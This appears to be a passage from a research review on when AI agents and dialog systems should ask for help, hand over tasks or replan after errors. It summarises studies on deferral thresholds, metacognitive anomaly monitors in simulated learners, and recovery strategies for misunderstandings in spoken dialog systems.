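| Always hand over | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| One-step threshold | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Finish first, then decide (tuned) | 95.9% | 0.140 | 0.181 |
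| Constant threshold (tuned) | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Optimal threshold | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The one-step threshold made the junior hand over 62 percent of tasks after a single step, when it had hardly any evidence. A constant threshold did almost as well as the optimal one, but only after Shaikh had tuned it. Several policies were more accurate than the senior alone, but this is an artifact of the simulation, in which the senior is equally reliable on easy and hard tasks. A real senior tends to fail on the same hard tasks as the junior.

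All of this depends on B's calibration, or how closely it matches the true chance of success. Shaikh proves that when the junior uses the one-step threshold, errors in B raise the cost of the decision by at most L times their average size. If B is off by 0.1 on average and a wrong answer costs 1, the added cost is at most 0.1.

Confident mistakes do the most damage. When Shaikh made 30 percent of the failing tasks produce the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent. The junior also handed over 37 percent of the time instead of 47, because those tasks looked fine. Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. The simulation only partly supports this, since the one-step threshold's cost was 29 percent higher than the optimal one's even with accurate estimates.

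Calibration alone isn't enough either. A junior that always reports its average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't distinguish good runs from bad ones. Shaikh recommends judging B by its squared error because it penalizes both poor calibration and failure to distinguish runs. Hathidara used the same measure as a training reward.

Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 short programming tasks with two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an older open model. The junior, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 62.3 percent of the tasks, and the senior, with 7 billion, solved 80.9 percent. The senior could solve only 54 of the 97 tasks the junior failed, so even perfect choices about when to hand over would have raised the success rate to only 83.3 percent.

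Near the start of the junior's answer, the running estimate was no better than chance at telling successes from failures, but by the end, a random success had a higher estimate than a random failure 76 percent of the time. With a constant threshold of 0.5, the junior handed over 37 percent of the tasks, on average 29 percent of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 74.7 percent. Letting the junior finish every answer before deciding took over 40 percent more generated text to reach about the same accuracy.

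That comparison treats a word from either model as equally expensive, although the senior model has more than four times as many parameters. It also covers only one pair of models and one set of tasks, and Shaikh didn't test the optimal threshold on them.

### When the helper is a person

If the person asked is always right and no further steps remain, Shaikh's threshold simplifies to 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error. For example, if an error costs four times as much as asking, an agent should ask whenever it is less than 75 percent sure. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives this rule and compares it with what language models do. Designers who don't want to assign a cost to errors can instead use conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting limits from past cases to keep the error rate below a chosen level.

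In one study, eight models were asked to predict recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals, and were told how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each case. GPT-5-mini asked for help in most cases only when the stated accuracy fell to about 53 percent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91 percent. Neither threshold was wrong, because the models hadn't been told how serious an error would be. But a company that replaced one model with the other would change when its agent asks for help, perhaps without noticing.

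Stating the costs helped, especially when the model also had more time to reason. With both, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and asking 87 percent of the time, up from 65 percent. A small Qwen model trained to write out the cost calculation chose correctly almost every time when it was told the accuracy, and about 84 percent of the time when it had to estimate the accuracy itself.

People make mistakes, and their reliability changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7 percent of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.7 percent in the late morning. If the agent's mistakes and the person's are equally harmful and asking has no downside, the agent should hand over a case only when the person's current chance of being right is at least as high as its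 own. In Shaikh's formula, an 11-point drop in the person's reliability lowers the threshold by 11 points.

How much this matters depends on the alternatives. In the tablet example, asking remains the best response until the person's success rate falls below 68 percent, provided their mistakes do no further harm. The agent also needs to know how reliable the person is. Mou and colleagues' system learns this only from cases it has handed over, so if it stops asking a tired person, it won't find out when they have recovered.

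Asking a person for help can make their later answers less reliable. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person whose accuracy rises briefly as they warm up and then falls with every additional request. Asking an easy question now can therefore make the person more likely to get a hard one wrong later, so the agent has to plan its requests over the whole session. The paper's system gave more accurate results than methods that assumed constant human accuracy, but the people in these tests were simulated and never recovered during a session.

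A person may also answer late or not at all. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes software assistants that a research group used for more than six months. The assistants' jobs included deciding whether a user would get to a meeting on time. If an assistant asked its user and waited for an answer, the other people at the meeting could be left waiting too, and the assistant might have no way to tell whether the user had seen its message.

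Scerri and colleagues replaced this single request with a planned sequence. An assistant could ask the user, postpone the meeting to gain time if the user didn't reply, and eventually take back the decision and make it alone. Each delay inconvenienced the other people at the meeting, so the assistant compared whole sequences before starting one. An agent that controls a machine must also be in a safe state before it waits.

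The agent can also keep working on the problem while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that lack a piece of information and can either search old records for it or ask a person. In one example, the records have a 60 percent chance of containing the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30 percent chance of success. The next search's chance falls to 21 percent after one failure and 14 percent after two.

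The person in this example is available half the time, so the agent waits two periods on average, at a cost of 1 each. Answering costs another 1, and a successful search saves all 3. A search costs 0.1, so it is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 3.3 percent. The agent should therefore stop after five failures. When to send the question depends on the cost of interrupting the person. If that cost is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If it is 8, the agent should ask only after three failed searches.

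An agent with other work to do can sometimes benefit from asking earlier, because it can do that work while waiting for a reply, whereas searching for the answer would take time away from the work. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against judging agents only by how rarely they ask.

When several agents ask the same person for help, answering one delays the others. In one of the paper's examples, one agent has an urgent task and will probably find its answer in the records, while another has a less urgent task and probably won't. The person should answer the urgent agent first. But if a third agent joins with a question only the person can answer, the person should start with the less urgent of the original two, because the urgent agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free for the third.

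Wang and colleagues designed a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. They tested it with language-model agents choosing suppliers. When searches were expensive and the person was available only a quarter of the time, its average cost was 11 percent lower than that of a policy that ignored these delays, though the result varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. When searches were still expensive but the person was always available, the two policies had the same cost. The model assumes that every answer is correct, so it does not address how agents should share a person who gets tired.

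## Experiments with simulated learning agents

To choose a response by expected utility, an agent needs to know how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. An agent whose surroundings have just changed may not know either. In 2006, Anderson and colleagues tested whether much cruder rules would still help. They changed the rewards in a simulated world without warning, then compared an agent that only kept learning with several that also watched for failed expectations. None of the agents could ask for help, so they could only ignore a failed expectation or replan in some way.

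### The learner and its world

The basic agent used Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns through trial and error which actions lead to rewards. The agent keeps a table with a number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. The number estimates how much reward the action will bring, with later rewards counting for less than immediate ones. After every action, the agent updates the entry:

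new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is its new situation, and max Q(s′, b) is the value of the best action there. The discount γ was 0.9. The learning rate α was 0.5, so each update moved an entry halfway toward the value calculated from the latest step. Suppose a step into a corner earns a reward of 10 and its entry starts at 0. The entry rises to 5 after one visit, 7.5 after two and 8.75 after three. The value then spreads back to squares farther away, shrinking by 10 percent with each step.

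The term in brackets is a residual, so a plain Q-learner already responds to every failed prediction. However, it corrects only one table entry at a time and cannot detect that the whole table is out of date.

The highest entry for each square gives the agent's policy, the direction it should take from there. The agent followed this policy 95 percent of the time and otherwise moved at random to keep exploring.

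The agent's world was a grid of 8 by 8 squares with rewards in two opposite corners. Whenever the agent collected a reward, the simulation moved the agent to a random square without one. The agent had 10,000 steps to learn a good policy. Then the two rewards changed abruptly, and the agent took another 10,000 steps. Anderson and colleagues tried 22 changes, running each one 20 times. An agent's score was its average reward per step divided by the best possible average. Because of the random moves, no agent could quite reach 1.

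To compare the changes, they estimated the size of each one:

size = T/16 + 3V⁺ + V⁻

T is the number of squares, out of 64, from which the agent should now head the other way. V⁺ is 1 if a penalty has become a reward, and V⁻ is 1 if a reward has become a penalty. Swapping rewards of 19 and 21 has size 0, because the agent can keep the same directions. Swapping a reward of 10 with a penalty of 10 has size 8.

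V⁺ has the largest weight because the agent has learned to avoid penalties and is unlikely to discover that one has turned into a reward. Only two squares adjoin each corner. Even from one of those squares, an agent that avoids the corner would enter it only through a random move in the right direction, which has a one in 80 chance.

The larger the change, the worse the standard learner performed afterward (correlation −0.85). The table compares the standard learner with five versions that had a monitor.

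| Version | After three mismatches | Average score after the change | Score in the last 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | No special response | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple monitor | Starts over | 0.545 | Not given |
| Sensitive monitor | Starts over | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | Moves mostly at random for 2,000 steps | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Fading exploration | Explores heavily, then less and less over 2,000 steps | 0.526 | 0.66 |
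| Graded response | Starts over or explores, depending on severity | 0.567 | Not given |

### Three strikes and start over

With the simple monitor, the agent erased its table and learned from scratch whenever it failed three times in a row to get the reward it expected. This helped more when the world had changed more, with a correlation of 0.79 between the size of the change and the ratio of this agent's score to the standard learner's. When the reward and penalty of 10 were swapped, the standard learner's table pointed to the wrong corner from every square, so an empty table was a much better starting point.

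When rewards of 19 and 21 switched places, the agent detected a real mismatch, threw away its policy and started over. The policy was still good and needed no repair, so for a while the agent did much worse than the standard learner, which had in effect ignored the mismatch.

The rule could also be slow to take effect. If the reward at a corner changes from 10 to −10, the corner's entry drops from 10 to 0 after one visit and to −5 after a second. Anderson and colleagues note that the agent wouldn't visit such a corner more than twice except by chance, so a third failed expectation could take a long time to occur.

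They then built the sensitive monitor, which also counted low average rewards and long waits between rewards as strikes. It responded faster to large changes but overreacted to minor problems, and some agents went through three or four policies in a single run. Its gains and losses almost canceled out, so its average score was only 0.001 above the simple monitor's.

Change was easy to detect under these conditions because each corner gave a fixed reward, so an unexpected reward always meant that the world had changed. A real sensor would sometimes misread the reward, and a rule that erases everything after three surprises could then erase a sound policy when nothing had changed. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the agent could compare its experience with a statistical model of the expected reward, but they didn't test this.

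### Exploring instead of starting over

Erasing the table is drastic, so two versions kept it and explored more after three strikes. One raised the share of random moves from 5 to 80 percent for 2,000 steps. The other also raised it to 80 percent, but then lowered it steadily back to 5 percent over 2,000 steps.

Both had lower average scores than the standard learner, because an agent that moves at random collects few rewards. By the end of the run, however, they had learned more about the changed world and were scoring higher than the standard learner. The steady explorer had the worst average of all six versions but the best reported score in the last 2,000 steps.

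The ranking therefore depends partly on when the experiment stops. Over 10,000 steps, the steady explorer trailed the standard learner by an average of 0.02 per step, but by the end it was ahead by 0.10 per step. If that lead had lasted, its total would have caught up after about 2,000 more steps. In a world that changes every few thousand steps, the same exploration might never make up for the early losses.

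### Grading the problem first

The last version chose between the two repairs. It gave each mismatch a number of points for severity:

| Mismatch | Points |
|---|---|
| A penalty has become a reward | 4 |
| An above-average reward has become a penalty | 4 |
| An above-average reward has lost more than a quarter of its value | 3 |
| A below-average reward has become a penalty | 2 |
| The wait for a reward is three times the average | 2 |
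| The average reward is below 80 percent of the expected level | 2 |
| Any other unexpected reward | 1 |

After three mismatches, the agent added up the points. If the total was more than 7, it started over. Otherwise it raised its probability of moving at random by a tenth of the total and let the increase fade over 2,000 steps. For example, if a reward dropped from 35 to 15 and the agent then collected it three times, the total would be 9 and the agent would start over. If the reward dropped from 21 to 19, the total would be only 3, so the agent would keep its table and begin by moving at random 35 percent of the time.

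Two waiting periods kept the agent from overreacting. After registering a long wait or a low average, it ignored further mismatches of those kinds for 50 steps, so that one bad stretch didn't count as three separate mismatches. After each repair, it made no others for 2,000 steps. An agent that has just erased its table is bound to do badly at first, and without this pause it could mistake its own relearning for a new fault and start over.

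The longer pause did little harm in this experiment because the rewards changed only once. If they had changed again during the pause, the agent wouldn't have responded until the pause ended. A designer who uses such a pause has to guess how long a repair takes to work and how soon the next fault is likely to come.

This version had the best average score, but it could badly underestimate a problem. If a change makes the agent avoid the corner that matters, the agent may notice only long waits and low averages. Each of these is worth 2 points, and the 6 points from three of them are too few to make the agent start over, however severe the problem is. Anderson and colleagues found that this is why the sensitive monitor, which always started over, could do better after the largest changes. They suggest forcing the agent to visit places that its policy avoids.

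At the other extreme, the lowest possible total is 3, so the agent always explored more after the third mismatch, even when the change was harmless.

Overall, the graded response improved on the standard learner by 0.037, or about 7 percent, and monitoring helped mainly after large changes. Anderson and colleagues designed this version after seeing how the earlier ones had handled the same 22 changes, so its score may be somewhat inflated. They reported that it always did at least as well as the standard learner, but a year later *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition* reported that it did worse than the standard learner after some medium-sized changes.

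Anderson and colleagues argue that the benefit could be greater for agents that stop learning once they are in use, but they didn't test this. The standard learner kept learning, so it would have adapted to any of these changes eventually. An agent with a fixed policy would go on making the same mistake until something prompted a repair.

### A tank that learned to shoot

None of the 22 changes made it impossible to earn a reward. The same research group also studied an obstacle that completely blocked an agent's plan in the video game Bolo, where players command tanks and try to capture stationary gun positions called pillboxes. *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition* describes a computer-controlled tank that plans to find the nearest pillbox, drive over it to capture it, and repeat.

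The plan worked until the researchers gave the pillboxes armor. A tank can't drive over an armored pillbox, and the pillbox shoots at it. Without a monitor, the tank kept pushing forward until the pillbox destroyed it. The game then supplied a new tank, which did the same thing.

The monitored version expected that driving somewhere would not destroy the tank. This expectation failed when the game reported a new tank. The monitor identified a flaw in the plan as the likely cause, compared the plan's past successes and failures, and found that they differed in the pillbox's armor. The tank had no action known to reduce armor, so it ranked the actions whose effect on armor was unknown and tried them until one, firing, worked. It added firing to its plan, shot at the next pillbox until the armor was gone, and drove over it.

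The agent replanned by experimenting. Retrying would never have worked, and the designers hadn't supplied the solution. But the descriptions of the test don't include how many tanks the agent lost or how often it succeeded, so the test shows that the method can work but not how well. The agent also discovered its mistake by being destroyed and found the remedy by trying actions with unknown effects, which is acceptable only because the game replaces lost tanks. A real vehicle would have to detect the danger while it was still intact.

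### Three linked catalogues

The designers wrote the graded learner's rules specifically for rewards on a grid. With the group's general-purpose monitor, an agent's designers would only have to state what the agent expects and which repairs it can make. The monitor would do the rest of the reasoning with three linked catalogues:

- Indications are the signs that something is wrong, such as a missing reward.
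- Failures are the possible causes, such as a faulty sensor or an outdated model of the world.
- Responses are the possible repairs, from general ones, such as "rebuild models", down to particular ones, such as erasing a Q-learner's table.

The group's own example is a Q-learner that steps left, expecting its horizontal position to drop by one, its vertical position to stay the same and a reward to arrive. Its position changes as expected, but no reward comes. This matches "reward not received" in the first catalogue, which links to two possible failures in the second, a faulty sensor or a faulty model. A more specific model failure is that the agent's predictions no longer fit the world. The third catalogue lists exploring more, learning faster or erasing its Q-table as repairs for that failure.

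Early versions mapped signs directly to repairs. The group added the middle catalogue because one sign can have several causes and one cause can produce several signs.

In Schmill, Oates and colleagues, in *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*, the catalogues form a Bayesian network, and the monitor ranks repairs by their expected cost, which it calculates as

expected cost = cost of the repair × (1 − chance that it works)

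This formula can lead the monitor to choose drastic repairs. Suppose erasing the table costs 20 and works 95 percent of the time, while extra exploration costs 2 and works 40 percent of the time. The formula gives an expected cost of 1 for erasing and 1.2 for exploration, so the monitor would erase first. But the agent loses everything it has learned whether or not erasing works. If the full cost is counted every time, and the agent can still erase the table when exploration fails, exploring first would cost 2 + 0.6 × 20 = 14 on average, compared with at least 20 for erasing first.

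Schmill and colleagues had not settled how the monitor should decide that a repair has failed, because some repairs take time and others work only sometimes. The graded learner used a fixed pause of 2,000 steps, which avoided this question.

The list of responses could also include asking for help. The agents in the grid and in Bolo had nobody to ask, so these experiments provide no evidence about when an agent should ask or how it should handle a slow or mistaken answer.

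### Tests of the general-purpose version

Schmill and colleagues acknowledge that the Q-learner is a poor test of the catalogues. It has so few possible failures and repairs that a programmer could easily anticipate them all. They therefore started to build a more demanding simulation of a Mars rover with seven actions and eight sensor readings and internal variables. The researchers could block the rover's route or make a sensor misbehave. The full design also included an interface for English commands and a program that enforced security rules, so that interactions between the parts could also fail.

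The published accounts of the general-purpose monitor contain much less data than the Q-learning study. Haidarian and colleagues report preliminary results showing that it suits many kinds of agents and anomalies, but give no figures. *A Broad Vision for Intelligent Behavior* (Perlis, Cox and colleagues, 2013) describes experiments comparing it with a monitor built into a dialog agent's reasoning, but these were still in progress.

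The claim that one monitor can serve any agent has weaker support than the claim that monitoring helps, because the best measurements come from Q-learners whose monitors were built for one task. Cox, Oates and Perlis (2011), in *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture*, note that the Q-learning version wasn't strictly metacognitive, because it adjusted the agent's behavior directly without reasoning about its beliefs. They also say that the general version has a weak model of perception and no memory of its own past experiences. It has no feeling of confidence during a task either, so it can't judge whether it is getting close to an answer.

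*Symbolic Anomaly Detection and Assessment Using Growing Neural Gas*, a later paper by Paisner, Perlis and Cox, did report numerical results, but only for detecting and classifying mismatches. The test used a simulated delivery world in which trucks and planes carry packages between cities. The detector counted facts of each type, such as how many packages were inside trucks, and compared recent counts with those from a normal period. The new version set its own limit for how large a difference should raise an alarm, which a person normally has to choose. It grouped the differences that occurred in normal operation and used the most extreme group as the boundary.

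Each set of test data contained 500 normal delivery plans and one or two batches of 100 in which some or all of the plans came from a world where planes, or trucks, could no longer be unloaded. Paisner and colleagues varied the share of affected plans across 11 levels, from none to the whole batch, and ran 50 trials at each level. They scored the detectors by combining the share of alarms that were correct with the share of anomalies caught. The automatic limit did slightly worse than the best hand-picked one on all three sets of data. But finding the best limit by hand required knowing which plans were abnormal, which an agent facing an unannounced change doesn't know.

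When every plan in a batch was affected, the detector also placed the truck and plane problems in separate groups, except at the very beginning and end of each batch. This could help an agent choose a repair. The detector's estimate of severity started low and rose as abnormal plans replaced normal ones in the recent data, so an agent that acted on the first alarm would underestimate the problem, as the graded learner sometimes did. No agent acted on these alarms, so the test can't show whether better detection would have led to better repairs.

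*Towards life-long adaptive agents* describes an agent that responds to failed expectations by learning new skills. The agent follows a library of plans and expects the space around it to look a certain way. When unexpected objects appear, it uses the difference between the expected and observed layouts to set a goal and a reward for a program that learns how to deal with them. The agent then adds the new skill to its library and keeps its old plans, which is a more selective repair than erasing a table. In tests in Minecraft and the robot simulator Gazebo, these expectations helped the agent learn faster than a reduced version that relied on reinforcement learning.

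## User studies of spoken and written dialog systems

Unlike the simulated learners, a dialog system (a program that people talk or type to) can always ask its user for help. It also depends on the user for information, so many of its failures start with a sentence it can't interpret or interprets wrongly. It can then ask the user to repeat the sentence, ask about something else, or continue without addressing the problem. Experiments with real users have compared these choices for more than twenty years.

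### Errors a system notices and errors it doesn't

A non-understanding occurs when a system gets no interpretation from what the user said, and a misunderstanding occurs when it gets a wrong one. For example, if a caller asks a booking system for a room on "Thursday morning", a non-understanding occurs if the speech recognizer returns garbled words that match no request the system can handle, and a misunderstanding occurs if it returns "Friday morning".

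A dialog system can detect a non-understanding because it expected a request and has none, but after a misunderstanding it has a valid request, so nothing seems wrong. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Error Handling in the RavenClaw Dialog Management Framework*, point out that a system with no means of judging its input will take a misunderstanding as fact and act on it. Systems usually guard against this by giving each interpretation a confidence score. If the score is low, the system asks the user to confirm the interpretation or discards it. If a misunderstanding gets past this check, the system depends on the user to object.

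A user's objection helps a dialog system only if the system can use it. Anderson and Perlis discuss an exchange with TRAINS-96, a program that controlled simulated trains. The user orders it to send the Boston train to New York, and it sends a train the user didn't have in mind. The user says "No" and repeats the order, and TRAINS-96 sends the same train again. "The Boston train" could mean, for example, a train that started in Boston or one that is there now, but the program interpreted the order the same way both times. If it had expected its action to satisfy the user, the "No" would have contradicted that expectation, and the program could have tried the other train or asked which one the user meant.

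ALFRED, a dialog program that uses the metacognitive loop, handles a non-understanding better. When a user tells it to send "the Metro" to Boston, it detects the unknown word, asks what "Metro" means, learns that it is another name for the Metroliner, and carries out the order. The question works because ALFRED has traced the problem to one word, so the user doesn't have to guess which part of the sentence failed. Both exchanges are illustrations and don't show how often such errors happen or how much harm they do.

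### What errors cost

Bohus and Rudnicky, in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (2005), measured understanding errors in RoomLine, a telephone system for booking 13 conference rooms on a university campus. The 46 participants, mostly students and staff, each had 40 minutes to attempt up to ten bookings. Their instructions were pictures, to avoid suggesting any particular wording. The 449 sessions contained 8,278 user turns, of which 17.0 percent were non-understandings and 13.5 percent were misunderstandings. Native English speakers completed 85.2 percent of their tasks, while the 12 non-native speakers completed 44.1 percent.

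One group of participants used a version of RoomLine that chose its response to each non-understanding at random. In this group, speech recognition errors caused 62 percent of non-understandings, and requests or wording that RoomLine couldn't handle caused about 30 percent. For example, a caller could "cancel" or "delete" a reservation but not "erase" one. RoomLine couldn't distinguish between these causes. Repeating the sentence might get past a recognition error, but "erase reservation" would fail every time.

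Some of the non-understandings were false alarms. RoomLine rejected any interpretation whose confidence score was below a threshold, and about 40 percent of the rejected interpretations were correct. These false alarms made up 17 percent of all non-understandings.

Throwing away some good interpretations can still be worthwhile, because acting on a bad one does more damage. Bohus and Rudnicky fitted an equation that predicts whether a caller will complete the task:

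log-odds of success = 5.28 − 7.41N − 16.62M

Here N is the share of turns that are non-understandings and M is the share that are misunderstandings. A misunderstanding therefore does 2.24 times as much harm as a non-understanding. If a correct interpretation does no harm, the system should reject an interpretation when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 7.41/16.62, or about 45 percent.

A simpler equation, which uses only non-understandings, predicts that task success falls from 90 to 52 percent as they rise from 10 to 30 percent of turns. Misunderstandings probably account for part of this fall, since a caller whose speech is hard to recognize is likely to suffer from both. In the combined equation, the same rise lowers success only from 95 to 80 percent if misunderstandings stay at 10 percent of turns. If misunderstandings rise to 30 percent instead and non-understandings stay at 10 percent,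 success falls from 95 to 39 percent. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the errors caused the failures.

### Ten responses to a non-understanding

RoomLine had ten ways to respond when it couldn't interpret what a caller said. The table gives an example of each, used after the system had asked whether the caller wanted a small room or a large one. Bohus and Rudnicky counted a response as a recovery if the system correctly understood the caller's next turn.

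| Response | What the system does | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Move on | Drops the question about size and offers a particular room | 64.4% |
| Full help | Sums up the search so far, explains the question and suggests answers | 58.5% |
| Short examples | Suggests answers | 56.5% |
| Repeat the question | Asks again in the same words | 49.2% |
| Long examples | Explains the question and suggests answers | 48.6% |
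| Ask for a rephrasing | Asks the caller to put it another way | 48.6% |
| Expand the question | Apologizes and asks again at greater length | 37.7% |
| Notify | Mentions that it may not have understood | 35.7% |
| Ask for a repeat | Asks the caller to repeat the answer | 33.7% |
| Silence | Waits, as if it had heard nothing | 31.2% |

The differences among the top three could be due to chance, and so could those among the bottom four.

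Moving on combines ignoring with replanning, because the system never tries to find out what the caller said in the failed reply and instead pursues the same booking through different questions. Most of the other responses ask the caller for help, with varying amounts of guidance. Callers who are asked to repeat themselves learn that something went wrong but not what to do about it, while examples show them which sentences the system can handle.

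Asking again can also start an error spiral, in which each failure makes the next one more likely. Users grow frustrated and may exaggerate their pronunciation, which makes their speech even harder to recognize. Moving on takes the conversation away from the question that caused the trouble. About half of the replies after the system moved on had new content, and RoomLine understood 63 percent of replies with new content, a higher share than for any other kind of reply. It understood rephrased answers no better than repeated ones.

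The 64.4 percent recovery rate probably overstates how well moving on works. RoomLine could move on only where the dialog had another route to a booking, and recovery may have been easier at those points. The rate also doesn't account for information the system failed to get. A caller's "yes" to a particular room is easy to understand, but the system still doesn't know what size of room the caller wanted. Bohus (2007) later acknowledged in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* that the recovery rate alone is a poor way to judge this response.

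### Choosing the right moment

The other group used a version of RoomLine in which a hidden person, called a wizard, picked one of the same ten responses after each non-understanding. The wizard had one or two seconds to decide.

Non-native speakers completed 57.4 percent of their tasks with the wizard, compared with 31.6 percent when responses were chosen at random. Native speakers completed 85.2 percent in both groups. They had fewer non-understandings to begin with, so choosing better responses could help them less. The wizard made no measurable difference to user satisfaction.

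The wizard asked for a repeat more often than it gave any other response, and this worked 53.0 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent when the system did it without knowing what had gone wrong. Asking for a repeat helps when a slamming door has drowned out the reply, but not when the reply uses words outside the system's vocabulary, and the wizard could hear the difference. The table above therefore ranks the responses only by how well they work when a system can't tell such cases apart.

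Bohus, the paper's first author, was the only wizard. He knew the system well and could listen to the callers. Bohus and Rudnicky chose this arrangement deliberately, because if even a wizard with these advantages had done no better than chance, there would have been little point in looking for a better policy. The experiment shows that a better policy exists, but not that a program could follow it. The two groups had only 12 non-native speakers between them, so a few unusually capable callers could account for part of the improvement.

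Bohus and Rudnicky then tried to learn a policy from the data. For each response, they fitted a model that predicted its chance of success from information available during the call, such as the noise level and the number of non-understandings in a row. The policy picks the response with the highest expected utility. But each model had only 46 to 90 training examples, and only five of the ten models clearly beat a constant guess.

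Bohus and Rudnicky evaluated this policy without trying it on callers, by looking at cases in which the wizard happened to make the choice the policy would have made. The recovery rate in those cases was 69.8 percent, compared with 50.1 percent for the wizard's choices overall. This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because a human expert and a simple program may agree mainly when the right choice is obvious.

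In the spring of 2006, Bohus ran a test on Let's Go!, a telephone line that gave people in Pittsburgh bus times at night. For the first two weeks, the system chose at random among the responses that handwritten rules allowed. One rule prevented it from asking callers to repeat themselves more than twice in a row. For the next six weeks, the system learned from its calls, which a person labeled each morning.

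To learn, the system had to test responses it had rarely tried, but without wasting too many calls on poor ones. It estimated a range for each response's chance of success and picked the response with the highest upper limit. A response with few trials has a wide range, so the system would try it until the range narrowed, then keep using it only if it worked.

The average recovery rate rose from 34.2 percent in the first two weeks to 38.9 percent in the last two. According to a curve fitted to the data, nearly all of the gain came in the first ten days of learning. Over time, the system moved on and offered examples more often, and asked callers to repeat or rephrase less often. The gain is small, and because the test compared different weeks, a change in the callers could have contributed to it.

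Bohus also had to exclude two responses from the test because the measure couldn't score them properly. One was offering to start over. Callers answer with "yes" or "no", which the system understands easily, so the offer would have counted as a success even when the caller lost all progress. The other was apologizing and hanging up, which leaves no next turn to score.

### Whether to tell the user

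RoomLine's best response didn't ask callers to repair the failed sentence. An earlier experiment had suggested that people also prefer not to ask for a repair when they can't understand a speaker. In *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies* (2003), Skantze paired eight users with eight operators in separate rooms. Each user had to find a way across a simulated campus but could see only the immediate surroundings. The operator had a map of the whole campus but couldn't see where the user was.

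The operator couldn't hear the user either, and had to read the output of a speech recognizer that got about 42 percent of the words wrong. The user heard the operator through a device that disguised the voice. Each pair did five tasks, for a total of 40 dialogs.

Skantze gave the operators no instructions on how to deal with errors. After a non-understanding, they about equally often signaled the problem (for example, by asking the user to repeat), continued with the directions, or asked a question about the surroundings. One operator asked whether the user could see a wooden house and got back "yes crossing address now". The operator then asked about a restaurant sign. If the user could see it, that would confirm the user's position without anyone having to repeat anything.

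After such questions, operators were less likely to have another non-understanding and more likely to understand at least part of the reply. The other two reactions brought no such improvement. The questions probably steered users toward words the recognizer knew and helped the operator make sense of a garbled reply. *Exploring non-understanding recovery*, Skantze's fuller analysis of the same dialogs, rules out shorter answers as the explanation, because replies averaged 8.6 words after the questions and 7.4 after a signal of non-understanding.

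Users also rated how well they had done on each task, and gave lower ratings when the task took longer and when the operator signaled more non-understandings. But the total number of non-understandings made no difference. In interviews, users said that the operator had almost always understood them, though the operator often had not.

The statistical evidence for this result is weak. It comes from eight users, and the operators chose when to signal a problem, so they may have done so only at the worst moments. The analysis accounted for task length but not for how serious each non-understanding was.

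*Recovering from Non-Understanding Errors in a Conversational Dialogue System* (Henderson, Matheson and Oberlander, 2012) describes a more controlled study, in which a system acted as a museum guide for 58 people. After three questions without a real non-understanding, the system discarded a question so that all users met a similar number of failures. After a failure, it always asked the first group to repeat the question. With the second group, it used a single alternative, either offering a choice of two topics or pretending that it had forgotten to mention an interesting fact. With the third, it mixed these alternatives with a general offer to tell the user more.

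Users who got the mixture rated communication with the system higher than users who got a single alternative or were asked to repeat themselves. The single alternative was not significantly better than asking for a repeat, so variety seems to have mattered as much as moving the conversation on. The mixture also let the system do more of the talking, so users asked fewer questions and there was less room for error. Users' enjoyment of the conversation was unrelated to how clear they were about what was happening when the system failed to understand them.

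Hidden errors did little harm in these tasks, which may be why the findings seem to favor hiding them. If one of Skantze's operators guessed the user's position wrongly, the user would soon notice that the wooden house wasn't there and could object. A visitor who asks about a sculptor and hears about the sculptures loses very little. But if a caller tells a booking system that one guest uses a wheelchair, and the system moves on without having understood, the caller will believe that the requirement is on record, and nothing in the rest of the call will reveal that it isn't.

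Other studies support telling users more when details matter. Skantze describes experiments in which Schlangen and Fernández added noise to conversations between people. At the same noise level, speakers asked for clarification much more often when one was dictating to the other than when they were solving a problem together. Henderson and colleagues cite work by Hockey and colleagues in which users completed more tasks when the system made its workings visible, and suggest the benefit applies mainly to conversations with a definite goal.

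A question about the task is therefore a good response when the user's answer will expose a wrong guess before it does harm. When a lost detail could change the outcome unnoticed, the system should tell the user what it missed. It can do this without just saying "please repeat", as ALFRED did when it asked about "Metro".

### When language models ask and when they guess

An assistant built on a language model can produce a plausible reading of almost any sentence, so it rarely has non-understandings like RoomLine's. It is more likely to misunderstand the user, which does more harm and is harder to notice. When a request is unclear, the assistant has to decide whether to ask or guess.

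*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people with language models in dialogs about a shared task and found that when the wording was ambiguous, people seldom asked for clarification and mostly guessed. Speakers often seemed to be vague on purpose, to save time, and the ambiguity caused trouble later in only one case. When people did ask, they usually acted first and then checked whether they had done the right thing, a strategy the models didn't use. Models trained to reason before answering asked more questions than other models. Prompting the others to reason step by step made them ask more, but still fewer than the models trained to reason. The study didn't examine whether the extra questions would have been useful.

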